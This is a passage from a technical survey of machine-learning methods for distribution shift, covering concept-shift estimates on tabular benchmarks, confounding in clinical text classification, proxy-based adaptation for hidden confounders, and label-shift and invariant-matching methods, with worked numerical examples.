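They also asked the language model GPT-4o to suggest hidden confounders. For the food stamps task, it suggested state economic policies, which could affect both income and receipt of food stamps. This is a plausible hypothesis, but it was not derived from the data.

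### Estimates larger than the maximum

A more basic fault in the estimates of concept shift is that most are impossibly large. Concept shift is measured as the conditional mutual information $I(Y;E\mid X)$, the amount by which knowing the environment $E$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$ once $X$ is known. It cannot exceed the entropy of $Y$, which for a yes-or-no label is at most 1 bit, or 0.69 nats. In seven of the eight datasets, the published estimate is between 1.88 and 2.13, above the limit in either unit.

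The other three estimates give a check. The chain rule for mutual information requires

$$I(X;E) + I(Y;E\mid X) = I(Y;E) + I(X;E\mid Y),$$

because both sides equal the information that the environment shares with $X$ and $Y$ together. Solving for the concept shift gives the last column below.

| Dataset | Label shift | Concept shift, published | Concept shift, from the chain rule |
|---|---|---|---|
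| Hospital readmission | 0.068 | 2.032 | 0.078 |
| Food stamps | 0.030 | 2.118 | 0.048 |
| Income | 0.075 | 2.059 | 0.096 |
| Public health insurance | 0.412 | 1.945 | 0.421 |
| Unemployment | 0.019 | 2.010 | 0.022 |
| Diabetes | 0.048 | 2.132 | 0.058 |
| Hypertension | 0.183 | 1.883 | 0.236 |
| ASSISTments | 0.260 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The estimator is probably the cause. Reddy and colleagues used a software library that estimates information from the distances between neighbouring data points. The standard version assumes continuous variables, but a table of labels and survey codes has many exact ties. The estimates differed from zero in statistical tests, but a biased estimator would reliably pass such tests even if the true value were zero.

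The chain-rule figures are only as good as the three estimates used to calculate them, and they don't identify the cause of concept shift. Taken at face value, they indicate that concept shift is present in every dataset and about as large as label shift, but far smaller than the published numbers suggest.

### Two inequalities that cancel a term

Reddy and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for learning relations specific to each environment. Let $\hat Y$ be a prediction computed from $X$. For any such prediction,

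$$I(Y;\hat Y) = I(X;Y\mid E) + J - I(X;Y\mid \hat Y),$$

where the interaction term $J$ can be written in two ways:

$$J = I(X;E) - I(X;E\mid Y) = I(Y;E) - I(Y;E\mid X).$$

The first term on the right of the formula is the information that $X$ carries about $Y$ within environments. The last is the information in $X$ that the prediction fails to use. $J$ disappears when a hidden confounder $U$ affects both $X$ and $Y$ and the distribution of $U$ shifts, provided that either $X$ causes $Y$ or $Y$ causes $X$ (Proposition 4.2 of the paper). In that case, an analyst should maximise the first term minus the last.

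When $X$ causes $Y$, the proof uses two inequalities. The first is $I(X;E\mid Y)\ge I(X;E)$, on the grounds that conditioning on $Y$ opens a path between $X$ and the environment, and it implies $J\le 0$. The second is $I(Y;E)\ge I(Y;E\mid X)$, on the grounds that conditioning on $X$ partly blocks the flow of information from $Y$ to the environment, and it implies $J\ge 0$. Together they force $J=0$, but neither holds in general. Open and blocked paths in a causal graph determine whether two variables can be dependent, not whether conditioning strengthens or weakens their dependence.

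The second inequality fails in a small example with two equally common environments. The confounder $U$ equals 1 in 90 per cent of cases in one environment and 10 per cent in the other. $X$ copies $U$ one time in a hundred and is otherwise set by a fair coin toss. $Y$ is 1 when exactly one of $X$ and $U$ is 1 (exclusive or, xor). The example has all the arrows the proposition requires.

$Y$ is 0 whenever $X$ and $U$ agree, which happens in 50.5 per cent of cases in both environments, so there is no label shift and $I(Y;E)=0$. But $X$ and $Y$ together determine $U$, which is a strong clue to the environment, so $I(Y;E\mid X)$ is about 0.53 bits. The inequality therefore fails, since it would require $0 \ge 0.53$.

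The proposition's conclusion also fails. $X$ and $Y$ are independent when the two environments are pooled, so no prediction from $X$ contains any information about $Y$, but the formula without $J$ gives 0.53 bits.

The error affects the practical advice. In this example, a rule that uses both $X$ and the environment can be right 90 per cent of the time, by predicting $X$ in one environment and its opposite in the other, while a rule that uses only $X$ can be right at most 50.5 per cent of the time. Information within environments therefore helps only if the predictor can also use the environment's identity, and $J$ accounts for the difference.

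In many of the real datasets, the estimated shift terms for the trained models nearly cancel, which Reddy and colleagues attribute to hidden confounding. But $J$ is also small whenever label shift and concept shift are both small, and it is zero if the environments do not differ at all.

The 2026 ICLR version keeps the argument. The slides for *When Shifts Happen* present the formula without $J$ as a theorem, with the same inequalities and average accuracies. A summary of the published paper on the website Paper Notes lists lower averages for boosted trees (64.35, 72.80 and 72.90 per cent) in the same order, and also describes the theorem as unchanged. Abbavaram, Verma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency* that boosted trees do well because they implicitly find environments that are robust to confounder shifts. Their slides start from the same two-term formula,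 so this explanation needs support that does not depend on the formula.

The original idea may still be right. When Reddy and colleagues simulated data with a hidden confounder, adding features that the confounder influences reduced the error. Hidden confounding is probably common in data about people's income and health, but it isn't established as the reason for the benchmark results. Interventions on $Y$ would explain many of them equally well.

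### The reply from the causal side

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined three of the datasets where causal features had performed worst relative to all features. Many features that Nastl and Hardt had labelled causal, such as race and place of birth in the income task, had some of the largest concept shifts, while many non-causal features had almost none. A model with all the features could therefore use stable relations that the causal model excluded. Machlanski and colleagues infer that the labels are wrong or that there are unmeasured confounders.

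The relation between $Y$ and one cause can also change because another cause has changed, or because the effect itself differs between environments. Employers in one region may discriminate more than those in another, for example, in which case race is a cause of income but its effect varies by region. In the task on public health insurance, the environments are people with and without a disability, and the features with large shifts include difficulties with memory and sight. Those difficulties count as disabilities, so they can vary only among people with a disability.

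The labels are judgements, as Nastl and Hardt acknowledge, and their checks make it unlikely that one mislabelled feature determines the result. A bigger problem is that their definition of a causal feature counts any feature that influences the outcome, whereas the theory concerns direct causes. Education affects diabetes mostly through weight, diet and other habits, but the conservative set leaves these out because diabetes might also influence them. For death in hospital, that set has five features out of 7,491. Even if every label is correct, there is no theoretical reason to expect invariance from a set that keeps remote causes and drops the intermediate steps.

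Choosing causal features doesn't produce a causal predictor. In the earlier linear model, the only feature is a cause, but least squares still overstates its effect. Nastl and Hardt trained ordinary models on each set of features, so their results are evidence about the shortcut of fitting an ordinary model to causal features, and much less about the rule that the theorem describes. Many analysts would take this shortcut, since nobody knows the true causal effects in these tables.

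A further defence is that the shifts are too mild. Machlanski and colleagues illustrate it with

$$y = ax + s\,b^\top r + \varepsilon,$$

where $x$ is the causal feature, $r$ stands for the non-causal ones, $\varepsilon$ is noise of variance 1 and $s$ changes from 1 in training to $-1$ in the test. Suppose that $x$ and $r$ are uncorrelated with mean zero, and that $b^\top r$ has variance $B$. The rule that uses only $x$ then has a mean squared error of $1+s^2B$, and the rule with all features has $1+(1-s)^2B$. At $s=-1$ these are $1+B$ and $1+4B$, so the causal feature wins. The two are equal at $s=1/2$, which means that the association has to lose more than half its strength before dropping $r$ pays off.

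The example supports causal theory less than it seems to. If we read it as a structural equation, $r$ is a cause of $y$, and changing $s$ intervenes on the outcome. The rule based on $x$ does better because it ignores an unstable feature, whether or not that feature is a cause.

Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024), in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, turn this point into a test for benchmarks. A dataset can reveal an advantage for causal methods only if the non-causal associations reverse or become sufficiently weak in the new environment. Where they reverse, models that are more accurate in the training environment are not reliably more accurate in the new one. In TableShift, models that are more accurate in the training environment mostly remain so in the new one, with a correlation of 0.81 across tasks and models. That figure mixes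 differences between tasks with differences between models, but it suggests that few of the associations reverse.

For most tasks, the small size of the shift may also explain why causal features did not win. The median loss of accuracy in TableShift is about 5 points, and 11 of the 15 losses are below 7. In simulations, Nastl and Hardt found that causal features did best only after a strong shift. But accuracy fell by 34 points on ASSISTments and causal features did not win there either, so a large loss of accuracy doesn't mean that the shift was of the kind causal predictors withstand.

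The last part of the reply is that the guarantee concerns the worst case, while a benchmark tests only the environments its designers held out. This is correct, and no number of such tests can refute a statement about arbitrarily large interventions on $X$. But it is a limited defence, because models using all features did at least as well as those using only causal features in each of the 16 tasks, and so also did at least as well in the worst of these environments. A classifier's error also cannot exceed 100 per cent, so it cannot have the unlimited losses that make the causal slope attractive in a linear model. An analyst who accepts lower accuracy in return for the guarantee needs a specific reason to expect a non-causal association to break down, and some assurance that $Y$'s own equation will stay the same.

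## Clinical text from several sources and proxies for a hidden confounder

A classifier trained on clinical notes from several hospitals can learn a non-causal association between a note's style and the diagnosis. Hospitals use different acronyms and templates, and a given diagnosis is more common in some hospitals than in others. The classifier can therefore identify where a note comes from and base its prediction on that hospital's diagnosis rate, which becomes misleading once the rates change.

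Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, define a provenance shift as a change in the link between a text's source and its label while the sources stay the same. In one of their examples, a site first supplies notes that its staff picked as likely to mention substance abuse. After deployment the site sends its ordinary notes, and the classifier overestimates substance abuse there. In the causal graph they assume, the source influences both the text and the label $Y$, which makes it a known confounder. A provenance shift changes how $Y$ depends on the source, so it is an intervention on $Y$.

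Suppose 20 per cent of notes from hospital A and 80 per cent of notes from hospital B record drug abuse. A note from A contains a phrase that is three times as common in notes with drug abuse as in notes without it. The odds of drug abuse are then $3 \times 0.25 = 0.75$, a probability of 43 per cent. If the two hospitals' rates swap, the odds become $3 \times 4 = 12$, a probability of 92 per cent. A classifier trained before the swap that recognises A's style still gives 43 per cent. If both rates had been 50 per cent in training, the classifier would give 75 per cent whatever the note's style. That is too high before the swap and too low after it.

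### Swapping the rates

Tan and colleagues created this swap in six text collections. Half of the training texts had a positive label and half came from each source, with positive rates of about 20 per cent in one source and 80 per cent in the other. They reversed these rates in the main test set. A classifier that used only the source to predict the label would be right 80 per cent of the time in training and 20 per cent in the test. They used BERT, a small language model by current standards.

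Three of the collections combine real sources: notes on drug abuse from two institutions, notes from patients admitted by different routes, used to predict death in hospital, and hate speech from two datasets. In the other three, an attribute such as the patient's sex serves as the source. The table gives the model's accuracy, in per cent, on the source where it did worse after the swap.

| Training method | Drug abuse | Death in hospital | Hate speech | Average of the other three |
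|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 83 | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 85 | 40 | 51 | 42 |
| Group DRO | 84 | 36 | 50 | 38 |
| Upsampling | 87 | 47 | 58 | 56 |
| Downsampling | 87 | 47 | 61 | 62 |

Downsampling discards texts until the label is equally common in both sources, and upsampling repeats the rarer ones. In most of the collections, these two simple methods beat nearly all of the 18 methods tested. LISA, the main competing method, mixes pairs of training examples and also tends to balance the data. The differences for drug abuse are about as large as the variation between random seeds, but the gains elsewhere are much larger. Pooled training still performed poorly even when the test data were used to choose when to stop training.

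Tan and colleagues also found that a model's accuracy changes almost linearly with the logarithm of the ratio between the two sources' rates, and they recommend using this line to forecast performance. Much of this relationship is arithmetic, because resampling changes only the mix of texts. Suppose a classifier is right on 90 per cent of texts whose label is the usual one for their source and on 50 per cent of the others. If the swap reduces the share of texts with the usual label from 80 to 20 per cent, the classifier's accuracy falls from $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 82$ per cent to $0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 58$ per cent. A hospital that knows its classifier's accuracy for each combination of source and label can do this calculation for any new rates.

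### Adjusting for a known source

Landeiro and Culotta (2016) introduced the design of these tests in *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias*. They predicted Twitter users' city (confounded by gender), the sentiment of film reviews (confounded by genre), and Canadian politicians' party (confounded by whether that party was in government). In one dataset, accuracy fell from 85 to 60 per cent as the link between confounder and label moved away from its training value.

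Their remedy borrows the back-door adjustment from causal inference. It needs the confounder $z$ for the training texts but not for the test texts, and predicts with

$$\sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\,P(z).$$

An ordinary classifier in effect weights the terms by $P(z \mid x)$, so a text's style affects the prediction by revealing its source. The adjustment uses the same weights for every text. In practice, Landeiro and Culotta add an indicator for each value of $z$ to the word features of a logistic regression. The indicators account for much of the confounder's association with the label, so the model relies less on words that merely reveal the confounder. In one setting this raised accuracy from 60 to 81 per cent.

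The adjustment does not give the correct probability after a provenance shift, because $P(y \mid x, z)$ has changed too. It only keeps the style from harming the predictions. It also seems to work better with linear models than with large networks. When Tan and colleagues tried it with BERT at default settings, it did better than pooled training on two of five collections and worse on three. For drug abuse, it scored 52 per cent and pooled training scored 83.

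In all of this work the analyst knows the source of every training text, and so can balance the data by source or add a source indicator. This makes the problem much easier than one with a hidden confounder, such as disease severity that was never recorded in the notes. *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints* (2017) partly addresses the harder problem by training a separate classifier to predict the missing confounder and then adjusting for the prediction. But the predictions contain errors, and Landeiro and Culotta, in *Robust Text Classification Under Confounding Shift* (2018), list noise in the confounder among the problems they encountered.

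### How a hidden confounder moves the correct prediction

Let $u$ be a hidden confounder with a few possible values. For a patient with record $x$, the correct prediction is

$$P(Y=1 \mid x) = \sum_u P(Y=1 \mid x,u)\,P(u \mid x).$$

Suppose $u=1$ means severe illness. Among patients with record $x$, the outcome occurs with probability 0.9 in severe cases and 0.1 in mild ones. If 80 per cent of these patients are severely ill, the correct prediction is $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$. In a new hospital where only 20 per cent of patients with the same record are severely ill, the correct prediction is 0.26. Illness affects the outcome in the same way at both hospitals, but a classifier that still predicts 0.74 at the new one is badly wrong. This error in the predicted probability corresponds to the linear model's error under a shift in $H$.

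If severity were on record in the training hospital, reweighting would fix this. Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*, write $p$ for probabilities in training and $q$ for those in the new environment, and show that

$$q(y \mid x) \propto \sum_u p(y \mid x,u)\,p(u \mid x)\,\frac{q(u)}{p(u)}.$$

Suppose the share of severe cases among all patients falls from 80 to 20 per cent. The ratio $q(u)/p(u)$ is then 0.25 for severe cases and 4 for mild ones. If 80 per cent of the training patients with record $x$ were severe, weighting by this ratio changes the severe share from 0.8 to 0.2 and the mild share from 0.2 to 0.8, and the prediction becomes 0.26.

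The ratio can come from unlabelled records. If a severity classifier flags 80 per cent of severe cases and 10 per cent of mild cases, and it flags 24 per cent of patients at the new hospital, then 20 per cent of the hospital's patients are severe cases. This is a standard correction for label shift, applied to $u$ instead of $Y$.

The formula requires that only the distribution of $u$ differs between the two hospitals, and that everything else has the same distribution given $u$. Provenance shift is a different problem because the outcome's rate changes within each source.

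### A line through two hospitals

When $u$ is hidden, the analyst needs a proxy, a measured variable that reflects $u$ imperfectly. Let $W$ be a flag that a triage nurse sets for 90 per cent of severe cases and 20 per cent of mild ones. The table below gives probabilities for patients with record $x$ at two training hospitals and a new one, but the analyst never sees the second column.

| Hospital | Severe | Flagged | Outcome occurs |
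|---|---|---|---|
| Training A | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Training B | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| New | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.26 |

The flag rate and the outcome rate both depend linearly on the share of severe cases, so all three hospitals lie on one line, which the analyst can estimate and use without knowing who was severely ill. Hospitals A and B give its slope, $0.24/0.21 \approx 1.14$. The new hospital can measure its flag rate of 0.34 without waiting for outcomes, and the line then gives an outcome rate of $0.50 - 1.14 \times 0.21 = 0.26$, which is correct.

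The nurses' flagging rates for severe and mild cases and the outcome probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 must stay fixed, and the flag must remain independent of $x$ and $Y$ among patients of equal severity. If the new hospital's nurses flag only 60 per cent of severe cases, the flag rate is 0.28 and the line gives 0.19, which is too low. If a new treatment cuts the outcome probability in severe cases to 0.6, the correct prediction is 0.20, but the line still gives 0.26. The new treatment is an intervention on $Y$, which again cannot be detected from unlabelled records.

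One training hospital gives only one point, which is not enough to determine a line. Comparing flagged and unflagged patients within hospital A underestimates the slope, because the flag is often wrong about severity. Their outcome rates are 0.86 and 0.37, which gives a slope of 0.49 and a prediction of 0.53 in the new hospital.

### More values, more environments

Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues (2024), in *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation*, turn the line into a general method. They look for a bridge function $m(w,x)$ that satisfies

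$$E[Y \mid x] = \sum_w m(w,x)\,P(w \mid x)$$

in every training environment, and then apply it with the new environment's $P(w \mid x)$. In the example, $m$ is 1.01 for flagged patients and −0.13 for the rest. These values are not probabilities. They are the heights of the line at flag rates of 1 and 0.

The method needs records, proxies and outcomes from several training environments, and records and proxies from the new one. If the confounder $u$ has $k$ values, the method needs at least $k$ environments and a proxy with at least $k$ categories, and the environments must differ enough. Every value of $u$ that occurs in the new environment must also occur in training. If the confounder is continuous, no finite number of environments is enough in general, although Tsai and colleagues expect the error to shrink as environments are added if the relationships are smooth.

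In three simulated tasks with three training environments each, the AUROC (the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) rose from 0.80 with pooled training to 0.88 in the first task, from 0.89 to 0.93 in the second, and from 0.85 to 0.86 in the third. Models trained on the new environment itself reached 0.94, 0.94 and 0.89.

A test on real chest X-rays was much less successful. The task was to recognise images without abnormal findings while the link between patients' sex and the label shifted. Age served as the proxy. With two training environments, the method barely beat pooled training and did no better than similar models that did not use the new environment. Tsai and colleagues suggest that the environments were too few, or too similar, given the amount of noise.

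The line's prediction is more sensitive to errors when the two points are close together. If hospital B had 70 per cent severe cases instead of 50, its point would be (0.69, 0.66), and an error of 0.01 in its outcome rate would move the prediction for the new hospital by 0.06. With the original hospital B, the same error moves it by only 0.02. The two environments in the X-ray test were also close together, with values of 0.1 and 0.2 for a quantity that the test varied up to much higher levels.

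### Concepts in place of extra environments

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues need only one training environment, but they also need another variable, a concept $C$. This is a measured summary through which the record affects the outcome, such as a physician's note on whether an infection is present and how far it has spread. Among patients with the same $C$ and the same $u$, the rest of the record must be unrelated to $Y$. Patients who share a concept but have different records can then take the place of different hospitals, because their records imply different shares of severe cases and so provide several points on one line.

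The method needs the record, the concept, the proxy and the outcome in the training data, but only unlabelled records from the new environment. Every subgroup in the new environment must also appear in training, and the confounder must be discrete, with no more values than the proxy or the record. For discrete data, an eigenvalue calculation recovers how the proxy depends on $u$, up to the naming of the subgroups, and the reweighting formula then adapts the predictor to the new environment. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues concede that the assumptions about $C$ and $W$ are usually untestable because they involve an unobserved variable.

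In their simulation, one subgroup grew from 10 to 90 per cent of the population. In the new environment, pooled training had an AUROC of 0.69, their neural-network version had 0.81, and reweighting with the true subgroups had 0.92. Correcting for covariate shift had 0.33, which is worse than chance. With a noisy proxy, their alternative based directly on the eigenvalue calculation did worse than no adaptation.

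Tsai and colleagues also give a version of their method that uses concepts. It handles continuous confounders without reconstructing $u$, but it requires concepts and proxies from the new environment as well. On the chest X-rays, with the radiologists' reports as concepts, it recovered much of the accuracy lost to the shift. The extra variable helped more there than a second training environment did.

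All of these methods need a proxy that responds differently to every value of $u$, or to every mixture of values that matters. If moderate and mild cases have the same flag rate but different outcomes, the flag cannot distinguish them. *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (2026) groups confounder values that the proxy cannot distinguish in such cases. Its method had lower errors than earlier proxy methods on synthetic and semi-synthetic data.

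### Bounded shifts in a linear model

The methods above adapt to a particular new environment. In *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance*, Oberst, Thams and colleagues (2021) instead fit one linear rule in advance for all confounder shifts up to a chosen size. They start from anchor regression but assume that the anchor is hidden, as smoking habits or social class often are, and that the training data contain only noisy proxies for it.

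Using a proxy in place of the anchor gives less protection than the analyst intends. Let $\rho$ be the share of the proxy's variance that comes from the anchor. With a single anchor of variance 1, anchor regression protects against shifts with a mean square of up to $\gamma$. With the proxy, the limit is $1 + (\gamma - 1)\rho$. At $\gamma = 6$ and $\rho = 0.4$, it drops from 6 to 3. The analyst could compensate with a larger $\gamma$, but $\rho$ cannot be estimated from one proxy alone. A second proxy with independent errors solves the problem, because the covariance between the two proxies comes only from the anchor. The resulting prediction rule has the same guarantee as one fitted with the anchor itself.

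Because the model is linear, overlap is not necessary here, and the confounder can take values that never occurred in training. Proxies from the new environment are also unnecessary, unless the analyst wants to tailor the rule to a shift of known mean and variance.

Oberst and colleagues tested this on hourly air pollution in five Chinese cities, training on three seasons and predicting the fourth, with temperature as the proxy. In 11 of the 20 combinations of city and season, cross-validation selected ordinary least squares. In the other nine, the mean squared error fell on average from 0.537 to 0.531, and to 0.525, a drop of about 2 per cent, when the rule also used the mean and variance of temperature in the test season. This targeted rule was better than least squares in eight of the nine cases and worse by 0.001 in the other.

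### A mixture of experts

The method in *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* (Prashant, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) needs less data than the other adaptive methods. Its training data must include either one discrete proxy or several sources, only one of which has to be labelled. It needs only unlabelled records from the new environment, and only at prediction time.

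The method first trains a network to estimate $P(u \mid x)$ by having it predict the proxy through a bottleneck with one slot for each value of $u$. It then trains a mixture of experts, with a separate output layer for each value of $u$, and weights the experts' predictions by $P(u \mid x)$. In a new environment, it keeps the experts fixed and reweights $P(u \mid x)$ by $q(u)/p(u)$.

As before, every confounder value in the new environment must occur in training, because a value absent from training has no expert. Prashant and colleagues also assume weak overlap, meaning that for each value of $u$, some records give that value a probability of at least $\eta > 1/2$. In the triage example, if some records belonged only to severe cases, their flag rate would directly give the figure of 0.9. The error in the estimated $P(u \mid x)$ is at most of order $(1-\eta)/(2\eta-1)$, which is about 0.06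 at $\eta = 0.95$ but 2 at $\eta = 0.6$, where the bound is of little use. Prashant and colleagues argue that records with many informative features bring $\eta$ close to 1.

The theorem concerns $P(u \mid x)$ and does not determine the experts' outputs. At a given $x$, the labels fix only the weighted average of those outputs. For example, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 average 0.74, and so do outputs of 0.8 and 0.5. If the weights are reversed, the first pair averages 0.26 and the second 0.56. The choice between such pairs depends on the form of the network, in which the experts share all layers but the last, and on records where one value of $u$ is nearly certain.

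On synthetic data, accuracy in the new environment rose from 48 per cent with pooled training to 90 per cent with a proxy, and from 47 to 81 per cent with several sources. For real data, Prashant and colleagues used US census records and removed the confounder. In the first three tasks below, a minority group made up 5 per cent of the training data and 95 per cent of the test data. In the last two, the mix of states differed between the training and test data. Accuracies are in per cent.

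| Task | Hidden variable | Pooled training | Best other method | Mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Disability | 67.0 | 70.2 | 70.9 |
| Public health insurance | Age | 77.6 | 78.0 | 80.9 |
| Long commute | State | 55.2 | 56.2 | 65.8 |
| Income | State | 80.5 | 85.6 | 88.3 |
| Same address as a year ago | State | 75.5 | 75.1 | 75.8 |

The comparison favored the invariant methods, which had the true confounder values during training, but they still did worse in every task. The comparison with the method of Tsai and colleagues is less fair, because that method needs both proxies and several environments, and Prashant and colleagues filled in whichever was missing with random noise. Two of the three proxies were also synthetic. The results show that reweighting works when a strong confounder shift is known to be present. Reddy and colleagues suspect such a shift in the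 tabular benchmarks, but no one has established that there is one.

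## The light tunnel: predicting a variable whose own mechanism changes

The proxy methods for a hidden confounder fail when the outcome's own equation changes, for example because a hospital adopts a new treatment. Prediction is still possible if the records include an effect of $Y$ that still depends on $Y$ in the same way. A change in $Y$ then shows up in that effect, even in records without outcomes. Several methods use this effect to adapt a model to one test population, but the analyst must already have unlabelled records from that population. They therefore give no guarantee for a hospital that has not yet supplied any data.

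### Label shift correction

In a pure label shift, only the frequencies of the labels change. An analyst can estimate the new frequencies from how often a classifier flags patients, as in the earlier severity example. Suppose 20 per cent of patients are infected in the training hospitals and 40 per cent in a new one.

The analyst can then correct each prediction. The overall odds of infection have risen from 0.25 to about 0.67, so every patient's odds rise by a factor of about 2.7. A record that indicated a 50 per cent chance of infection in training now indicates a 73 per cent chance. *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traces this correction to work by Lipton and others in 2018. With more than two labels, estimating the new frequencies requires solving a system of equations, and several later variants make the solution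 more stable.

A change in $Y$'s equation produces a pure label shift only when the predictors are all effects of $Y$. Suppose half of all patients get a high dose of a drug, and organ failure follows in 60 per cent of them and in 20 per cent of the rest. High-dose patients make up 75 per cent of the failures. In a new hospital, half the patients still get the high dose, but the failure rate is 40 per cent at both doses, so high-dose patients make up only half of the failures. The overall failure rate is 40 per cent in both places and the distribution of doses is the same, so a correction based on the dose would change nothing, even though the dose no longer predicts failure.

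### When the effects shift as well

New hospitals may also measure the effects of $Y$ differently. *Domain adaptation under structural causal models* (Chen and Bühlmann, 2020) works out an example in which the outcome and all the predictors shift. In hospital terms, the only predictors are two blood markers, one that rises with lactate and one that falls with it. Average lactate, relative to a reference value, is 1 in the training hospital and −1 in the new one. Each marker also reads 2 units lower in the new hospital at the same lactate level.

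A popular adaptation method, domain invariant projection, predicts from features that have the same distribution in the training and test data. Here it selects the falling marker, whose distribution looks unchanged because the drop in lactate raises the marker by 2 and the new analyser lowers it by 2. The method therefore predicts the old average lactate in the new hospital and is wrong by 2 units on average. The first column of the table gives the mean squared errors for this example. The second gives the errors when the new analyser raises the falling marker by 2 instead of lowering it.

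| Rule | Both markers read lower | Falling marker reads higher |
|---|---|---|
| Best linear rule for the new hospital | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Least squares from the training hospital | 0.20 | 1.48 |
| Causal predictor | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Domain invariant projection | 4.07 | 4.20 |

The causal predictor has no causes to use as inputs, so it predicts 0 for every observation. Least squares uses the difference between the two markers. It does well in the first column only because equal changes in the two analysers cancel out of that difference.

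Unlabelled records cannot show which of these changes occurred. Chen and Bühlmann give a second example, in which a single marker equals twice the lactate level plus noise and averages 3 in the new hospital. The marker data would be the same if average lactate had risen from 0 to 1.5, if it had risen to 1 and the analyser had added 1 unit, or if it had stayed at 0 and the analyser had added 3.

To get further, an analyst needs a conditionally invariant component, which is a feature whose distribution given $Y$ is the same in every environment. One method, the conditional invariance penalty, searches for such features across several labelled training environments. Chen and Bühlmann's method, CIRM, then uses them as a stand-in for $Y$. It removes the part of the other features that is correlated with the stand-in and matches only what remains between the training and test data.

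Their theorems give the exact benefit for shifts in means. Suppose ten markers respond one for one to lactate, the noise variance is 0.2 for lactate and 0.1 for each marker, and only one marker has a new analyser. A 2-unit shift in lactate then adds 4 to the error of domain invariant projection, but only about 0.01 to that of CIRM. The CIRM theorem requires the markers' own shifts in the new hospital to be combinations of shifts seen among the training hospitals. Anchor regression is likewise limited to shifts in directions seen in training.

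Wu and colleagues take a similar approach to classification. They estimate the new label frequencies from conditionally invariant features alone and reweight the training data to match, so the correction works even when other features have shifted. The invariant features can also reveal a bad model without any test labels. If a classifier based on them has a known error rate of 10 per cent in the new environment, and another classifier disagrees with it on 45 per cent of cases, the other classifier must be wrong in at least 35 per cent of cases. This check can detect when domain invariant projection has learned a feature whose correlation with the label reverses in the test data.

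These guarantees apply when all the predictors are effects of $Y$. Chen and Bühlmann show that when some predictors are causes and others are effects, the standard versions of all three methods can do worse than the causal predictor. An analyst who already knows which predictors are causes can reduce the problem to the effects-only case. Chen and Bühlmann describe the general mixed case as open.

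### The invariant matching property

Du and Xiang (2022), in *Learning Invariant Representations under General Interventions on the Response*, make progress on the mixed case for linear models, and they allow the coefficients in $Y$'s equation to change. (Later work by Du and colleagues used the same kind of relation to find direct causes.) One of their examples is

$$Y = a_eX_1 + X_2 + N_Y, \qquad X_3 = Y + X_1 + N_3,$$

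where $X_1$, $X_2$ and the noise terms are independent and normal with variance 1, and $a_e$ differs between environments. Let $X_1$ be the vasopressor dose, $Y$ the lactate level and $X_3$ a marker that responds to both.

The best prediction of the marker from the two causes of lactate is $(1+a_e)X_1 + X_2$. The best prediction of lactate from all three variables is $\tfrac12(a_e-1)X_1 + \tfrac12X_2 + \tfrac12X_3$. Both change with $a_e$, but the relation between them does not:

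$$E[Y\mid X] = \tfrac12E[X_3\mid X_1,X_2] - X_1 + \tfrac12X_3.$$

Du and Xiang call this an invariant matching property. An analyst learns the coefficients ½, −1 and ½ from training hospitals, then regresses the marker on $X_1$ and $X_2$ in the new hospital and puts the predicted marker into the formula. This regression requires no outcomes from the new hospital. The training data must come from several hospitals with different values of $a_e$, because within a single hospital the predicted marker is a fixed combination of $X_1$ and $X_2$, and a regression cannot determine the three coefficients separately.

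Suppose $a_e$ is 1 and 3 in two equally large training hospitals and −2 in the new one. In the new hospital, the mean squared error is 17 for a rule fitted to the pooled data on the two causes, 2.33 for pooled least squares on all three variables, and 0.5, the lowest possible, for the matching rule. However, the marker minus the dose equals lactate plus $N_3$, so using this difference to predict lactate gives an error of 1 for every value of $a_e$. The stable marker therefore accounts for most of the improvement, and the unlabelled data halve the remaining error.

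The relation no longer holds if the variance of $N_Y$ changes, because the best weight on the marker changes too. Du and Xiang replace it with a relation for predicting $Y$ from its causes alone, which in this example is $E[Y\mid X_1,X_2] = E[X_3\mid X_1,X_2] - X_1$. This relation is exact, but it does not use the individual patient's marker. If the variance of $N_Y$ rises to 4, the resulting rule has an error of 4, while the marker minus the dose still has an error of 1, so an exactly invariant relation does not always give the best predictions.

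As in the search for direct causes, $Y$ needs at least one direct effect among the predictors.

### The binary case

When the outcome is a class label, the method uses the probability of each class instead of a linear prediction. *Mining Invariance from Nonlinear Multi-Environment Data* (Goddard, Du and Xiang, 2024) gives a version for two classes that works even when the type of model that generates $Y$ changes between environments. *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (Goddard and Xiang, 2026) extends it to any number of classes.

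Take an effect of $Y$, which they call a child, and let $x$ be a set of predictors that includes the child's other causes. Let $g_1(x)$ be the child's mean among cases with label 1, and $g_2(x)$ its mean among cases with label 2. The child's overall mean at $x$ is a weighted average of the two:

$$E[\text{child}\mid x] = g_1(x)\,P(Y=1\mid x) + g_2(x)\,\big(1-P(Y=1\mid x)\big).$$

Solving for the probability gives

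$$P(Y=1\mid x) = \frac{E[\text{child}\mid x] - g_2(x)}{g_1(x) - g_2(x)}.$$

The two label-specific means come from labelled training data, and the overall mean comes from unlabelled test data. If the mean is 3 for label 1 and 1 for the other label, and the test average is 1.5, the probability of label 1 is $0.5/2 = 0.25$. This is the same calculation as in label shift correction, done separately at each $x$ and using the child instead of a classifier's flags. It makes no assumption about how $Y$ is generated, so $Y$'s equation may change in any way.

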